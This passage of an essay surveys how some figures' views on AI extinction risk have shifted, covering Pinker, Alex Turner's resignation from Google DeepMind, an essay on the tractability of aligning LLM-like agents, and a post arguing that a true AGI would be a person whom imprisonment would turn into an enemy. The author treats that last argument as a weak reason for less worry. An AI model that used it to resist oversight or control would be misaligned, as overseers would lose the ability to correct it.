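Pinker has moved in the same direction, though not nearly as far. He now says he takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained agents seriously, and he wants independent oversight of AI companies. He still thinks most extinction scenarios are "preposterous".

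Movement toward skepticism has attracted less attention, perhaps because it doesn't lead people to resign. Alex Turner did resign from Google DeepMind, but over its contract with the American military. Turner trained as an alignment researcher and was once one of the most highly rated contributors to LessWrong. He told Shapira, in *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%*, that technical work on alignment was going better than expected, though he still put the chance of catastrophe at 25%. *against doom and pause ai*, by segyges, quotes an essay that records a larger shift. Over six months, its writer had come to believe that aligning "current LLM-like agents" was fairly straightforward and that ordinary research had a good chance of managing it within ten years. The restriction to current agents is important because Amodei's second reason concerns systems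 that rewrite themselves.

Turner and that essay were both responding to how research was going, but the post *why i no longer find rationalist ai safety arguments* gives a philosophical reason. It argues that a true AGI would be a person, able to create knowledge and entitled to freedom and property, and that imprisoning it would be the surest way to make it an enemy. This may be a good argument for treating an AGI decently, but it is a weaker reason to stop worrying, because people with freedom and property have still started many wars.
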